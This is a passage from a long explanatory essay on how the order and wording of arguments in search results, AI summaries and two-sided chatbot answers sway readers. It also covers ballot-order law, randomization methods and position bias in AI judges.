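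Noticing the bias without help did not protect people. Among those who had no warning, the measure was 67.9% for people who noticed the bias and 36.8% for those who did not. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later paper from Epstein's group, suggests that people may trust computer output too much. A warning seems to protect people in a way that noticing alone does not, perhaps because it tells them to be cautious about the ranking.

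Epstein and colleagues reported that only alternating the results prevented the effect entirely. With alternation, someone who opens just the top two results reads one page for each candidate. But one candidate still has to come first. On the researchers' scale, the biased lists scored about 2.8 in either direction, while the alternating list scored 0.39 in Cameron's favour. They used only one alternating list, so they couldn't test whether starting with Miliband would have changed the result. The experiment shows that alternation removes the large shift, but a small advantage for whoever comes first could remain.

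### Labels for people with strong opinions

Most of the people in Epstein's experiments had little reason to prefer either candidate. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) instead studied 203 people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. In the biased lists, the top four results all opposed the participant's own view. In the balanced lists, the top four were neutral, meaning they gave either no arguments or equally many on each side.

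Some participants also saw a label saying whether each result was for, against or neutral. People who saw labels opened a more diverse set of results, but the researchers found no evidence that opinions changed systematically. That doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, since they were meant to get people to consider more than one side. But opening pages from both sides may not make a reader less certain of her view.

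Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, followed this up with 257 participants and the same three topics. They replaced the fixed lists with 40 different rankings for each level of bias. Lists more biased against a participant's view led people to open more results they disagreed with, but people also seemed to use the search page less. In total, 19% of participants searched without opening any result.

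Labels increased the diversity of what people read only after Cau and Tintarev removed that 19% from the analysis. Removing those people could bias the result, because the labels or the ranking may have affected who gave up. If labels drove away the people least willing to read the other side, those who remained would look more open-minded even if the labels had changed nobody's reading.

Both teams used software to label the results, but included only those it had classified correctly. The software that Wu and colleagues trained scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A real search engine would therefore mislabel some pages, and a wrong label could mislead readers more than no label.

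### Three searches in a row

People often search more than once before making up their minds. Wang and Liu had 1,321 participants make three searches on one of four topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Everyone started with an opinion and had to open at least three results in each search. Some sessions contained one or two biased searches, some contained none, and others included a search that favoured the opposing view or hid results the participant was likely to agree with.

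The level of bias made no significant difference to how much attitudes changed. On average, people's views became 0.76 points less extreme after the first search, on a scale from −3 to 3, and hardly changed after the next two. This moderation may not have come entirely from what they read. Wang and Liu suggest that participants may have thought the researchers expected them to change their minds. People chosen for holding an opinion also tend to give a milder answer the next time they are asked, because some of their first answers were more extreme than usual.

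The ranking did change what people read. In the first search, 93% of those with a balanced list opened results from both sides, compared with 67% of those whose top three results supported their view and next three opposed it, and 27% of those whose top six all supported it. Every session also included at least one balanced search, which gave people another chance to read the other side, so these differences might not show up in attitudes even if exposure strongly affected opinion.

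By contrast, Epstein's group later found shifts of 17.8% to 30.9% on topics other than candidates (*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*). If this measure works as it does for two candidates, these shifts amount to roughly 9 to 15 percentage points. One likely reason for the difference is that Epstein's participants had no strong views, while everyone in Wang and Liu's study already had an opinion.

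The distance between the two sides may matter too. In the British election experiment, readers had to go past 15 pages favoring one candidate before reaching the first page favoring the other. In Wang and Liu's biased lists, the first opposing result was in fourth or eighth place. A two-paragraph answer that presents both sides is closer to Wang and Liu's lists, since the other side is only a few lines away.

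### A search page and an AI-made podcast

In *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 483 Americans used a search page and listened to an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, in one order or the other. The topics included abortion, gun control and whether obesity is a disease. Both the search page and the podcast supported a position, opposed it or were neutral. The experiment varied the medium and the viewpoint but not the order of arguments within a text, so it can't show whether the first or last argument has an advantage.

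Wang and colleagues report that attitudes changed more when the podcast came first (p = 0.034), but in their statistical model that result is for attitudes before people had read or heard anything. The differences in how attitudes changed afterwards were not significant. The share of people who ended with the attitude they began with was also nearly the same, at 41.6% for those who started with the podcast and 41.2% for those who started with the search page.

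The podcast may have been more persuasive than the search page, whether people heard it first or second. The researchers made eight comparisons between a one-sided and a neutral version, and two were statistically significant. Both significant differences were in how far people's views moved while they listened to the podcast. People who started with a supporting podcast moved 0.64 points further in favour of the position, on a seven-point scale, than those who started with a neutral one. People who heard an opposing podcast after the search page moved 0.51 points further against the position. With eight comparisons, though, one or both results could be due to chance.

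## AI answers that set out both sides

A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot also writes the text. Someone who asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal gets one answer, in which the same system has selected, ordered and worded the arguments. The table shows some of these choices.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Which side opens | Supporters | Opponents |
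| Which side closes | Opponents have the last paragraph | Supporters get a short reply |
| Name of the practice | Assisted dying | Assisted suicide |
| Verbs | Opponents claim that safeguards fail | Opponents point out that safeguards fail |
| Length | Two arguments on each side | Three on one side, one on the other |
| Examples | General statements on both sides | A named patient on one side |
| Last sentence | Much depends on how far we value personal choice. | Much depends on whether the law can protect vulnerable patients. |

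Some of these are easy to miss. "Point out" implies that the safeguards do fail, while "claim" suggests doubt. Both closing sentences sound neutral, but each leaves the reader thinking about one side's main concern.

None of the experiments below swaps the order of the two sides in an AI answer, though some come close. Their most direct evidence is about where a whole AI text appears on a page, and there is less on wording. The angina testimonials, although written by people, are still better evidence on named examples.

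### Where an AI summary appears

Search engines now often put an AI summary above the results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary at the top, some had one in the middle and some had none. Each summary stressed either benefits or harms. The table gives the effects on people's attitudes, in standard deviations.

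| Comparison | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| A summary instead of none | 0.25 more favourable | 0.27 less favourable |
| At the top instead of in the middle | 0.10 more favourable | 0.17 less favourable |

A shift of 0.25 would raise public support from 50% to about 60%. Moving the summary to the top had a smaller effect, which could easily be due to chance for the summary of benefits. Placement made no clear difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

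The summary of benefits changed attitudes more among people who trusted AI more and among people who were less familiar with the topic. Ballot order similarly matters most where voters know least.

Placement may have had an effect because people were more likely to read a summary at the top than one halfway down. Each summary also gave only one side, so the experiment tested the position of a one-sided text among search results, not the order of two sides within an answer.

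In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI text and another source disagree. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read each product's Amazon description and then, in either order, an AI summary of its customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The researchers had changed the tone of some summaries, so a glowing summary could accompany bad reviews or the reverse. Participants rated the product after each stage.

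The AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

The belief-adjustment model predicts recency when people give a rating after every step, so the summary should have had more influence when it came last. It did not, probably because the two sources were not independent. Someone who has just read several bad reviews has good reason to distrust a summary that describes the same reviews as glowing. The arguments for and against assisted dying aren't related in this way, because neither is presented as a summary of the other.

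*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges of AI-written debates were right more often when the correct side spoke first. However, the study used only four stories, and the speaking order did not vary within a story.

### A balanced chatbot and a retold text

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared one-sided chatbots with a balanced one. Their 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot always disagreed with the participant, another always agreed, and the balanced one replied with an argument for the participant's view and an argument against it.

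Nine of the 29 people who used the balanced chatbot (31%) gave a different opinion afterwards, although Song and colleagues had expected it to change few opinions or none. The share was about the same with the chatbot that always agreed (33%) and higher with the one that always disagreed (59%).

This doesn't establish that balanced arguments changed anyone's mind. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so we don't know how many would have changed their answer anyway, and the researchers counted going from a definite view to being unsure as a change. Even if all the changes were real, we can't tell from the 31% whether the chatbot favoured a side, because people could have moved in opposite directions. The researchers also didn't vary which argument came first. In their example of a balanced reply, the chatbot begins with the argument that supports the user's own view.

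In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), some participants read a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, with arguments about free speech, educational value, safety and the university's reputation. Other participants read a version that AI models had retold about 100 times, each time working from the previous retelling.

Readers of the original rated it 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, while readers of the retold version rated theirs 4.46. Both versions covered the same considerations, so checking which arguments each one included would not have revealed the difference. Readers of the retold version also rated safety as more important than readers of the original did (4.43 against 4.00), but the two groups rated the importance of free speech and educational value about the same.

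A chatbot normally rewrites a source once, not 100 times, so the change in an ordinary answer should be much smaller. The large drop was also in how balanced the text seemed, which doesn't show how much it sways readers. As with decision aids, readers can overlook a slant they agree with or object to wording that sways nobody.

### Summaries that change the tone of their sources

A single summary can still differ in tone from its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often this happens by having four large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews.

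They measured tone by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, label every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. If a summary's label differed from its source's, they counted the tone as changed.

They also tested whether summaries gave too much weight to the opening of the source. They split each source into three equal parts and used software to score how closely the summary's meaning matched each part. A summary counted as favouring the opening if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first part than for the middle.

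| Sources | Tone changed | Favoured the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, range across models | 14.5% to 34.5% | 5.4% to 7.6% |
| News interviews, range across models | 21.9% to 26.2% | 4.0% to 6.1% |
| Average of all eight results | 21.86% | 5.94% |

Most changes in tone were to or from neutral. No model completely reversed the tone, from positive to negative or the other way round, in more than 4% of its summaries of either kind of source. In summaries of news interviews, shifts from negative to neutral were more common than shifts from neutral to negative.

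Some of the changes may be labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 product reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. Suppose it mislabels 8% of texts, and that its errors on a source and its summary are independent. Even if every summary kept the tone of its source, the labels would then differ in about 15% of cases:

2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15

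That is about the rate the researchers found for three of the four models on product reviews. The real number of false alarms is probably lower, since an ambiguous review and its summary will often get the same wrong label. But the calculation shows that we can't read 21.86% as the share of summaries that really changed the tone.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet's apps and low weight, complains about its storage and battery, and then decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary of it negative. Yet the summary mentions the good points, the bad points and the return, so many readers would probably call it fair.

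The 5.94% should be read with similar caution. People often put their main point first, in which case a good summary should resemble the opening. The measure also leaves out summaries that favour the middle, so it can't be used to work out whether the opening has an advantage overall. The average similarity scores suggest a small one. For example, Llama-3-8B's summaries of product reviews had an average similarity of 0.855 to the first part and 0.837 to the middle.

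Asking a model to be fair did not reliably help. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and to cover the whole review, the share of its summaries that favoured the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. Its summaries became closer in meaning to every part of the review, but closest to the first part.

The models were GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open ones, all far behind current systems, so the percentages may not apply to today's chatbots. No readers took part, although Alessa and colleagues planned a study with them. The figures therefore measure how often a label changed, not how often a summary would have changed someone's opinion.

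### Models that are swayed by what they read

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. If the order of the search results affects the model, its answer could be slanted even when the two sides look evenly matched.

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's trait lists to test this. He gave three models 200 pairs of imaginary job candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same three good traits and three bad ones, but one list began with the good traits and the other with the bad. When the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, the results were as follows:

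| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating with good traits first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Higher rating with bad traits first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Same rating | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

Where the order mattered, the last traits mostly counted for more, whereas Asch's students had given more weight to the first. But when both candidates appeared in the same prompt and the model was asked to choose one, ChatGPT picked the candidate with the good traits first 65.5% of the time and the other 31%. Gemini was evenly split, and Claude declined to choose in all 200 cases. So for ChatGPT, the direction of the effect depended on the form of the question. Hämäläinen ran the tests in January 2025, and all three companies have since replaced those models.

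In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had models debate political topics as a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, in all six speaking orders. In the early rounds on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three speakers leaned further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, after ten rounds, who had spoken first usually made no difference to their positions.

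The order of the arguments may therefore affect a model less if it goes over them many times. A chatbot that reads a few search results and answers straight away is more like the debaters in the first round. That comparison is only suggestive, because most of the models were small and another model judged their positions.

The arguments a model reads can also sway it. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models about 107 disputed issues, such as school uniforms and the ethics of drone warfare. They gave the models no arguments, an equal number for each side, three for one side and one for the other, or arguments for one side only. On many issues, the arguments changed which side a model chose.

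Triedman and Shmatikov put the arguments in random order because Su and colleagues had already found that larger models favour later evidence, so their experiment doesn't measure order effects. They also made the models choose a side. A model that switches sides in such a test might still write a fair account of both when asked.

### What developers test

Two large developers have published tests of political neutrality. In October 2025, OpenAI described one in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and others with a liberal or conservative slant. A model then graded each answer for five faults:

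- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- giving political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side where several views are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model checked whether the two responses were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the chatbot refused only one of the requests.

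Neither test swaps the order of the sides within an answer. Anthropic's test swaps the politics of the request, which is a good way to check whether a chatbot writes longer, more polished and less reluctant answers for one side than for the other. It doesn't measure whether readers of a two-sided answer lean towards the side that comes first.

OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage is closer, but the grader looks at one answer at a time. Suppose a chatbot puts the liberal side first in 90% of its answers. Each answer might look balanced to the grader, because one side has to come first. Someone would have to count which side came first across many answers to find the pattern, which would be easy to do without testing any readers.

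Both tests also use a model as the grader, and models can be sensitive to order too. A grader biased towards whatever came last might rate an unbalanced answer as balanced.

The developers' written guidance covers content and wording more than order. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to describe significant views fairly and to give the strongest case for each position on disputed moral questions. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for neutral rather than politically loaded terms, and for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. A model could follow all of this guidance and still present the same side first every time.

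### Using deliberation as a standard

Even a good measure of how much an answer influences readers doesn't show whether the influence was bad. Someone who changes her mind after reading an answer on assisted dying may have been swayed by the order of the arguments, or she may have learned something. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing the effect of AI conversations with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups and questions experts from competing sides. Organisers ask for the participants' opinions before and after.

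The argument for this standard is that people who disagree about a policy may still agree on a fair way to think about it, and then they don't have to settle which conclusion a chatbot should encourage.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 people talk with one of six AI models, either about one of the poll topics or about travel. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations about them. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern, so the content of the conversations probably mattered.

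The polls had brought people's opinions closer together, but after the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

This standard is less useful for order effects. Suppose a chatbot always gives the supporters' case first, and this adds 0.3 points of support, on a scale from 0 to 10, to each of the 65 proposals. Adding the same amount to every result does not change the correlation with the polls, so the chatbot would appear to match deliberation just as well as before. Researchers could look for such a shift by comparing the average change in support, but they would need some other reason to attribute the difference to order.

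Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to curate the briefing material and can't do so from a neutral standpoint. The material also has to appear in some order. The researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did.

### Whether an answer can be neutral

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that this kind of influence is often unavoidable. Their example is a school cafeteria where children tend to take the food that is easiest to see and reach. The cafeteria's manager could arrange the food to improve the children's health, to increase profits or at random. She can't give them what they would have chosen anyway, because what they choose depends on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein call someone in her position a "choice architect".

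A chatbot's developer is in a similar position, since every answer needs an order and a wording. If these choices affect readers, the developer can't avoid influencing them, so it makes little sense to criticise an answer merely for having some influence.

The argument depends on order having an effect. A writer has to put one side first, but that choice may not sway readers. The law students in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment gave almost the same sentences whichever demand came first. If readers of two short paragraphs behave the same way, either order is neutral for practical purposes. Wording is less likely to be neutral, since support for assisted dying in Gallup's poll differed by 19 points between two descriptions of it.

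Any version of an answer may influence readers, but that doesn't entitle the developer to choose whichever one moves them in the direction it prefers. In *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that people's surroundings always affect their choices, but they see a moral difference between unintended influence and a deliberate attempt to use the flaws in people's judgment to get them to choose something. In the second case, someone else is taking over part of their deliberation, even if they remain free to choose differently.

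Thaler and Sunstein can reply that a good choice architect steers people towards what they themselves would consider better for them. This is plausible for lunch, since most parents and many children would agree that fruit is healthier than cake, but much less plausible for assisted dying, where people disagree about which opinion is better. So their defence of deliberate nudges is weakest on the questions where a two-sided answer is most appropriate.

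Hausman and Welch's distinction is harder to apply once a developer knows about the effect. Suppose a company learns that support for assisted dying is 4 percentage points higher when the supporters come first. If it keeps that order and ten million people read the answer, about 400,000 more of them will end up in favour than if they had read the reverse. The company may not want this result, but it foresees it and could easily change the order. Keeping the order knowingly seems worse than keeping it unknowingly, though not as bad as choosing it to win people over. Randomising the order would remove any intention to favour a side, but each reader would still see one side first.

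This could give developers a reason not to measure the effect, so it is better to hold them responsible also for what they could easily have found out, at least when millions of people read their models' answers.

### Swapping the order for real readers

The missing test would randomly assign readers to see the two sides of the same AI answer in one order or the other, then ask whether they support the proposal. Each side has to make sense in either position, and readers shouldn't be asked any questions between the two, because answering partway through can change the order effect.

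Suppose the researcher wants to be able to detect a difference of 4 percentage points when support is close to 50%. With n readers for each order, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

standard error = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n) = √(0.5 / n)

At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Therefore:

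0.04 = 2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

n = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.04)² = 2,450

The test needs about 2,450 readers for each order, or 4,900 altogether. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample, so detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 9,800 readers for each order.

Samples of this size are feasible. *DeliberationBench* had 4,088 participants, and if researchers had split that many people evenly between two orders, they could have detected a difference of about 4.4 points with the same power. They could also use a smaller sample if they asked for readers' opinions a week or so beforehand. If those earlier opinions accounted for half the variation in the later ones, the study would need roughly half as many readers.

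A good test would use a few dozen questions and several models, since in any single answer the supporters' case might happen to have the stronger opening sentence or the more memorable argument. It should also record how far people scroll, to help separate the effects of order from the effects of how much of the answer they saw.

The study could also compare two wordings using the same 4,900 readers, with about 2,450 still in each group for each comparison. But testing whether wording matters more for the side that comes first would take about 19,600 readers to detect a 4-point difference, because, as in the tamoxifen trial, the margin of error for a difference between two order effects is twice as large as for a single order effect.

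## Randomizing the order, and other remedies

A writer who has to put one side first can choose which one at random. Many election officials do this because the first name on a ballot tends to have an advantage. But a "random order" can mean one draw for everybody, a rotation, or a new draw for each reader, and these methods have different effects.

### One draw for everybody, or a rotation

California officials list candidates by a randomly ordered alphabet. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, gives an example in which the letters C, W, L, G and T come up in that order. Candidates called Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams would then appear as Cohen, Williams, Li, Garcia, Tawa. The draw gives all five the same chance of coming first, but Cohen still gets the whole advantage of being listed first.

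North Carolina keeps the ordinary alphabet and draws a starting letter, then decides at random whether to run the alphabet forwards or backwards. This is simpler, but it doesn't give everyone the same chance of coming first. If the alphabet runs forwards, Tawa comes first for any starting letter from M to T (8 of the 26), while Williams comes first only for U, V and W. Running it backwards half the time makes the chances more equal, but Li would still come first 25% of the time and Williams only about 17%.

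Rotation starts with one order and moves the top name to the bottom in each new district or precinct, so each candidate comes first in about the same number of places. The guide also describes rotating the starting letter of the randomized alphabet instead of the names, but this would work badly in a statewide race. Over 26 districts, Garcia would come first in 16 and Li in only one, because no candidate's name begins with any of the letters in the long run just before G.

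Even rotating the names doesn't equalise how often one name comes before another. In the example, Williams comes before Li in four of the five possible rotations. This doesn't matter for a text with two sides, which has only two possible orders, but it could matter for an answer that compares five policies.

### Ballot order in court

California listed incumbents first on ballots until 1975. According to the MIT Election Lab, the state's Supreme Court accepted in *Gould v. Grubb* that the top position gives a candidate a significant advantage, and held that assigning it alphabetically was unconstitutional. The court required a method that gives every candidate an equal chance of being listed first.

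The court cited W. James Scott's study of ten districts with no incumbent running, which attributed about 5% of each candidate's vote share to ballot position. Later research on California's statewide primaries found a smaller advantage, about 2 percentage points, for major-party candidates. Even a small advantage can decide a close race, so the legal argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

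A single random draw for ballot order gives every candidate an equal chance of being listed first, but one candidate still gets all the extra votes that come from that position. Someone who loses narrowly after an unlucky draw was treated fairly in one sense, but might have won if the order had been rotated across ballots.

Changing the order of candidates on a ballot can't stop voters from confusing two similar names. In 2026, Alaska Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican, faced a challenger named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., who had filed to appear as "Dan J. Sullivan" with the same party label. Alaska rotates the order of its candidates, so some voters could see the two names next to each other. The senator sued to have his opponent removed from the ballot.

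The Alaska Supreme Court considered ballot order among other factors and let the challenger, also named Dan Sullivan, stay on the primary ballot. But the state listed the senator as a registered Republican and the incumbent, and the challenger by name only. Rotating the order of names can spread the advantage of being first among the candidates, but it can't help voters distinguish candidates with the same name.

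### A fresh draw for each reader

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) examined what happened to papers at different places on the list. The order depended on when staff finished processing each paper and was unrelated to signs of quality such as having a highly cited author, so in effect all subscribers received the same random order.

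Being listed first brought a paper 33% more abstract views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The last paper on the list also gained views and downloads, though fewer than the first. Feenberg and colleagues think this is probably because busy readers skim the list and look mainly at the most prominent places.

This is mostly an exposure effect, since economists can't be influenced by a paper they never open. The effect on citations is still striking, because citing a paper normally takes more thought than clicking on it, and these readers have a professional interest in finding the best work.

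In September 2015 NBER's president, James Poterba, announced that each message would list the papers in its own random order, "to avoid inequities across working papers". Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias* quotes his email, and Feenberg and colleagues confirm the change in a footnote. If all 23,000 subscribers received the same 20 papers, each paper would come first in about 1,150 messages, usually within about 65 of that number.

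The new method is fairer to authors, but it gives subscribers no reason to skim less. Each of them probably still pays too much attention to whichever paper is at the top of her own list.

### What the draw changes and what it doesn't

Suppose a million people read an AI answer that sets out both sides of the debate on assisted dying. Of these, 4% side with whichever argument comes first, and the rest split evenly regardless of order. If the argument in favour always comes first, 520,000 people end up in favour: half of the 960,000 unaffected readers plus all 40,000 of the others. The table compares this with the other methods.

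| Method | Readers who end up in favour | Readers whose conclusion depends on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters first for everybody | 520,000 | 40,000 |
| One random draw for everybody | Either 520,000 or 480,000 | 40,000 |
| Each order for exactly half the readers | 500,000 | 40,000 |
| A fresh draw for each reader | About 500,000, usually within 200 | 40,000 |

The first method splits readers 52 to 48 and the last about 50 to 50, but the final column is the same for every method. With a fresh draw, about 20,000 people favour assisted dying only because the supporters came first, and about 20,000 oppose it only because the opponents did.

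Whether this matters depends on what readers are deciding. In a referendum, only the total counts, and the two groups offset each other. But if the order of the benefits and risks leads a woman to the wrong decision about taking tamoxifen, another woman's opposite mistake doesn't help her.

Drawing one order at random and showing it to everybody can still be useful. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 political questions and makes one draw for each. The left-wing side would come first in about 500 answers, usually within 32 either way. Each answer could still tilt opinion on its own question, but neither side would gain systematically. A newspaper that prints the same page for everybody can use this method too.

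### When the two orders don't cancel out

The table assumes that both sides gain equally from coming first, but candidates on ballots don't always gain equally. Suppose instead that 6% of readers side with the supporters if the supporters come first, but only 2% side with the opponents if the opponents come first. Support is then 53% in one order and 49% in the other. Randomizing the order for each reader gives 51% support on average, even though the readers whom order doesn't affect are evenly divided.

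Moral judgments can be lopsided in this way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked academics about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one case, somebody saves the five by flipping a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the second, somebody pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar, and in the third, somebody pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant rated the switch case and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

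| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Pushing the hiker | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping a person | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The order changed the rating of the switch case by a full point, but the ratings of the other two by only 0.3 and 0.5. With the order randomized, the switch case averages 3.7, which is slightly on the good side of neutral but half a point worse than the rating people gave when they had read nothing else. We can't tell from randomizing which of these ratings better measures what people think.

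*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that this pattern is systematic. It claims that order affects only actions that people normally find acceptable, and only straight after an action they find unacceptable. The largest change in the ratings above was in the case the paper predicted, but people also judged the other two cases somewhat less harshly when they came second, which suggests that "only" is too strong.

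The halves of some texts can't be swapped without rewriting. If the opponents' paragraph begins "These safeguards will miss some patients", it makes sense only after the supporters have mentioned the safeguards. A writer could describe the proposed law in a neutral opening paragraph, so that each side can refer to it whichever comes first. But if one argument replies to another, she has to leave it out, let both sides reply, or keep a fixed order.

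A random order can also mislead readers who expect the more important side to come first, because randomizing doesn't change that expectation.

Randomizing the order afresh for each answer creates another problem when people use a chatbot repeatedly. Someone who asks about assisted dying on Monday and again on Friday may see the sides in a different order and wonder whether the chatbot has changed its position. The developer could avoid this by randomizing the order once for each user and question, then storing the result. The two orders would still balance across users. Randomizing only once per user would be a mistake, because some people would then see the left-wing side first on every question.

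Randomizing the order doesn't correct the other ways a text can favour a side. If the answer uses the term "assisted suicide", every reader sees it in either order. If the opponents' case includes a named widow's story and the supporters' case has only general claims, her story is just as vivid in either position. Any argument the writer left out is missing from both versions.

### Asking an AI judge twice

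Developers often use one AI model to judge which of two answers is better, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which three models compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B.

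*BayesJudge* (2026) reports which position each of three models favoured when its two verdicts conflicted:

| Judge | Conflicting pairs | Chose the first answer both times | Chose the second answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 |

The remaining pairs followed neither pattern. All three models leaned towards the second answer, but DeepSeek did so much less than Claude, so the same correction may not suit every model.

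With an AI judge, a researcher can often remove the effect from each individual comparison. Let q be how strongly the judge prefers answer A to answer B when position plays no part, and let b be the bonus it gives to whichever answer comes first. Then:

score for A when it comes first = q + b

score for A when it comes second = q − b

average = q

If q is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the scores in the two orders are 0.8 and −0.2. The judge picks A in one order and B in the other, but the scores average 0.3, a slight preference for A. If the judge favours the second answer, b is negative and still cancels. As *DIAL* (2026) explains, researchers can also add order to a standard statistical model of paired comparisons and estimate its effect from many pairs at once.

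Many researchers use a cruder rule. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie if the judge's preference changes with the order. In the example above, a tie would discard a real but weak preference for A. This is reasonable if the researcher mainly wants to avoid declaring false winners.

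Running each comparison once, in a random order, takes half as many runs as testing both orders. The sample code in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) does this. If the judge always picked the second answer, whatever it contained, the random order would stop either system from gaining an advantage over thousands of comparisons, but each verdict would be no better than a coin toss. Drawing a new random order for each human reader has the same weakness. Running both orders would reveal the problem after a few pairs.

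Averaging works only if the bonus is the same size for both answers, and *DIAL* cites evidence that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and how hard the comparison is. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the scoring criteria can also bias a judge, and swapping the answers doesn't change that order. Swapping also doesn't help with other biases that *CARE* (2026) reviews, such as favouring answers because they are longer, sound more confident or contain irrelevant numbers.

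Averaging works for a model mainly because the second run can start without any memory of the first. Another part of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment suggests that a person can't start fresh in this way. Participants answered two problems like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One problem described its outcomes as people saved and the other as deaths.

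The wording strongly affected the first answer. On the second problem, choices were closer to those the opposite wording had produced on the first, as if people were partly sticking to their earlier answer. Averaging one person's two answers is therefore not the same as averaging two fresh judgments.

### Warnings and interruptions

Another approach is to leave the order alone and try to make readers less sensitive to it. The psychologist Abraham Luchins tested this in work reported in a chapter of Hovland's 1957 book. His participants read two paragraphs about a boy called Jim, one making him seem outgoing and the other shy. Without any intervention, they tended to judge Jim by whichever paragraph came first. Luchins warned some people against relying on first impressions, and gave others an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, between the paragraphs. Both methods weakened this primacy effect,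 and they could also produce a recency effect, in which the second paragraph had more influence.

An intervention that replaces primacy with recency only moves the advantage from the first paragraph to the last, so the text still isn't neutral. Inserting an arithmetic problem halfway through an answer on assisted dying would also annoy most readers, and some would leave before reaching the second side.

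Warnings are more practical. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) cites Lawson's 1968 review of jury research, which described a study where warning decision makers about first impressions had some success in reducing primacy. But Lawson expected the first argument to have the advantage, and most later mock trials have found that the last one does. If jurors already give too much weight to what they heard last, telling them to distrust their first impressions could make the problem worse.

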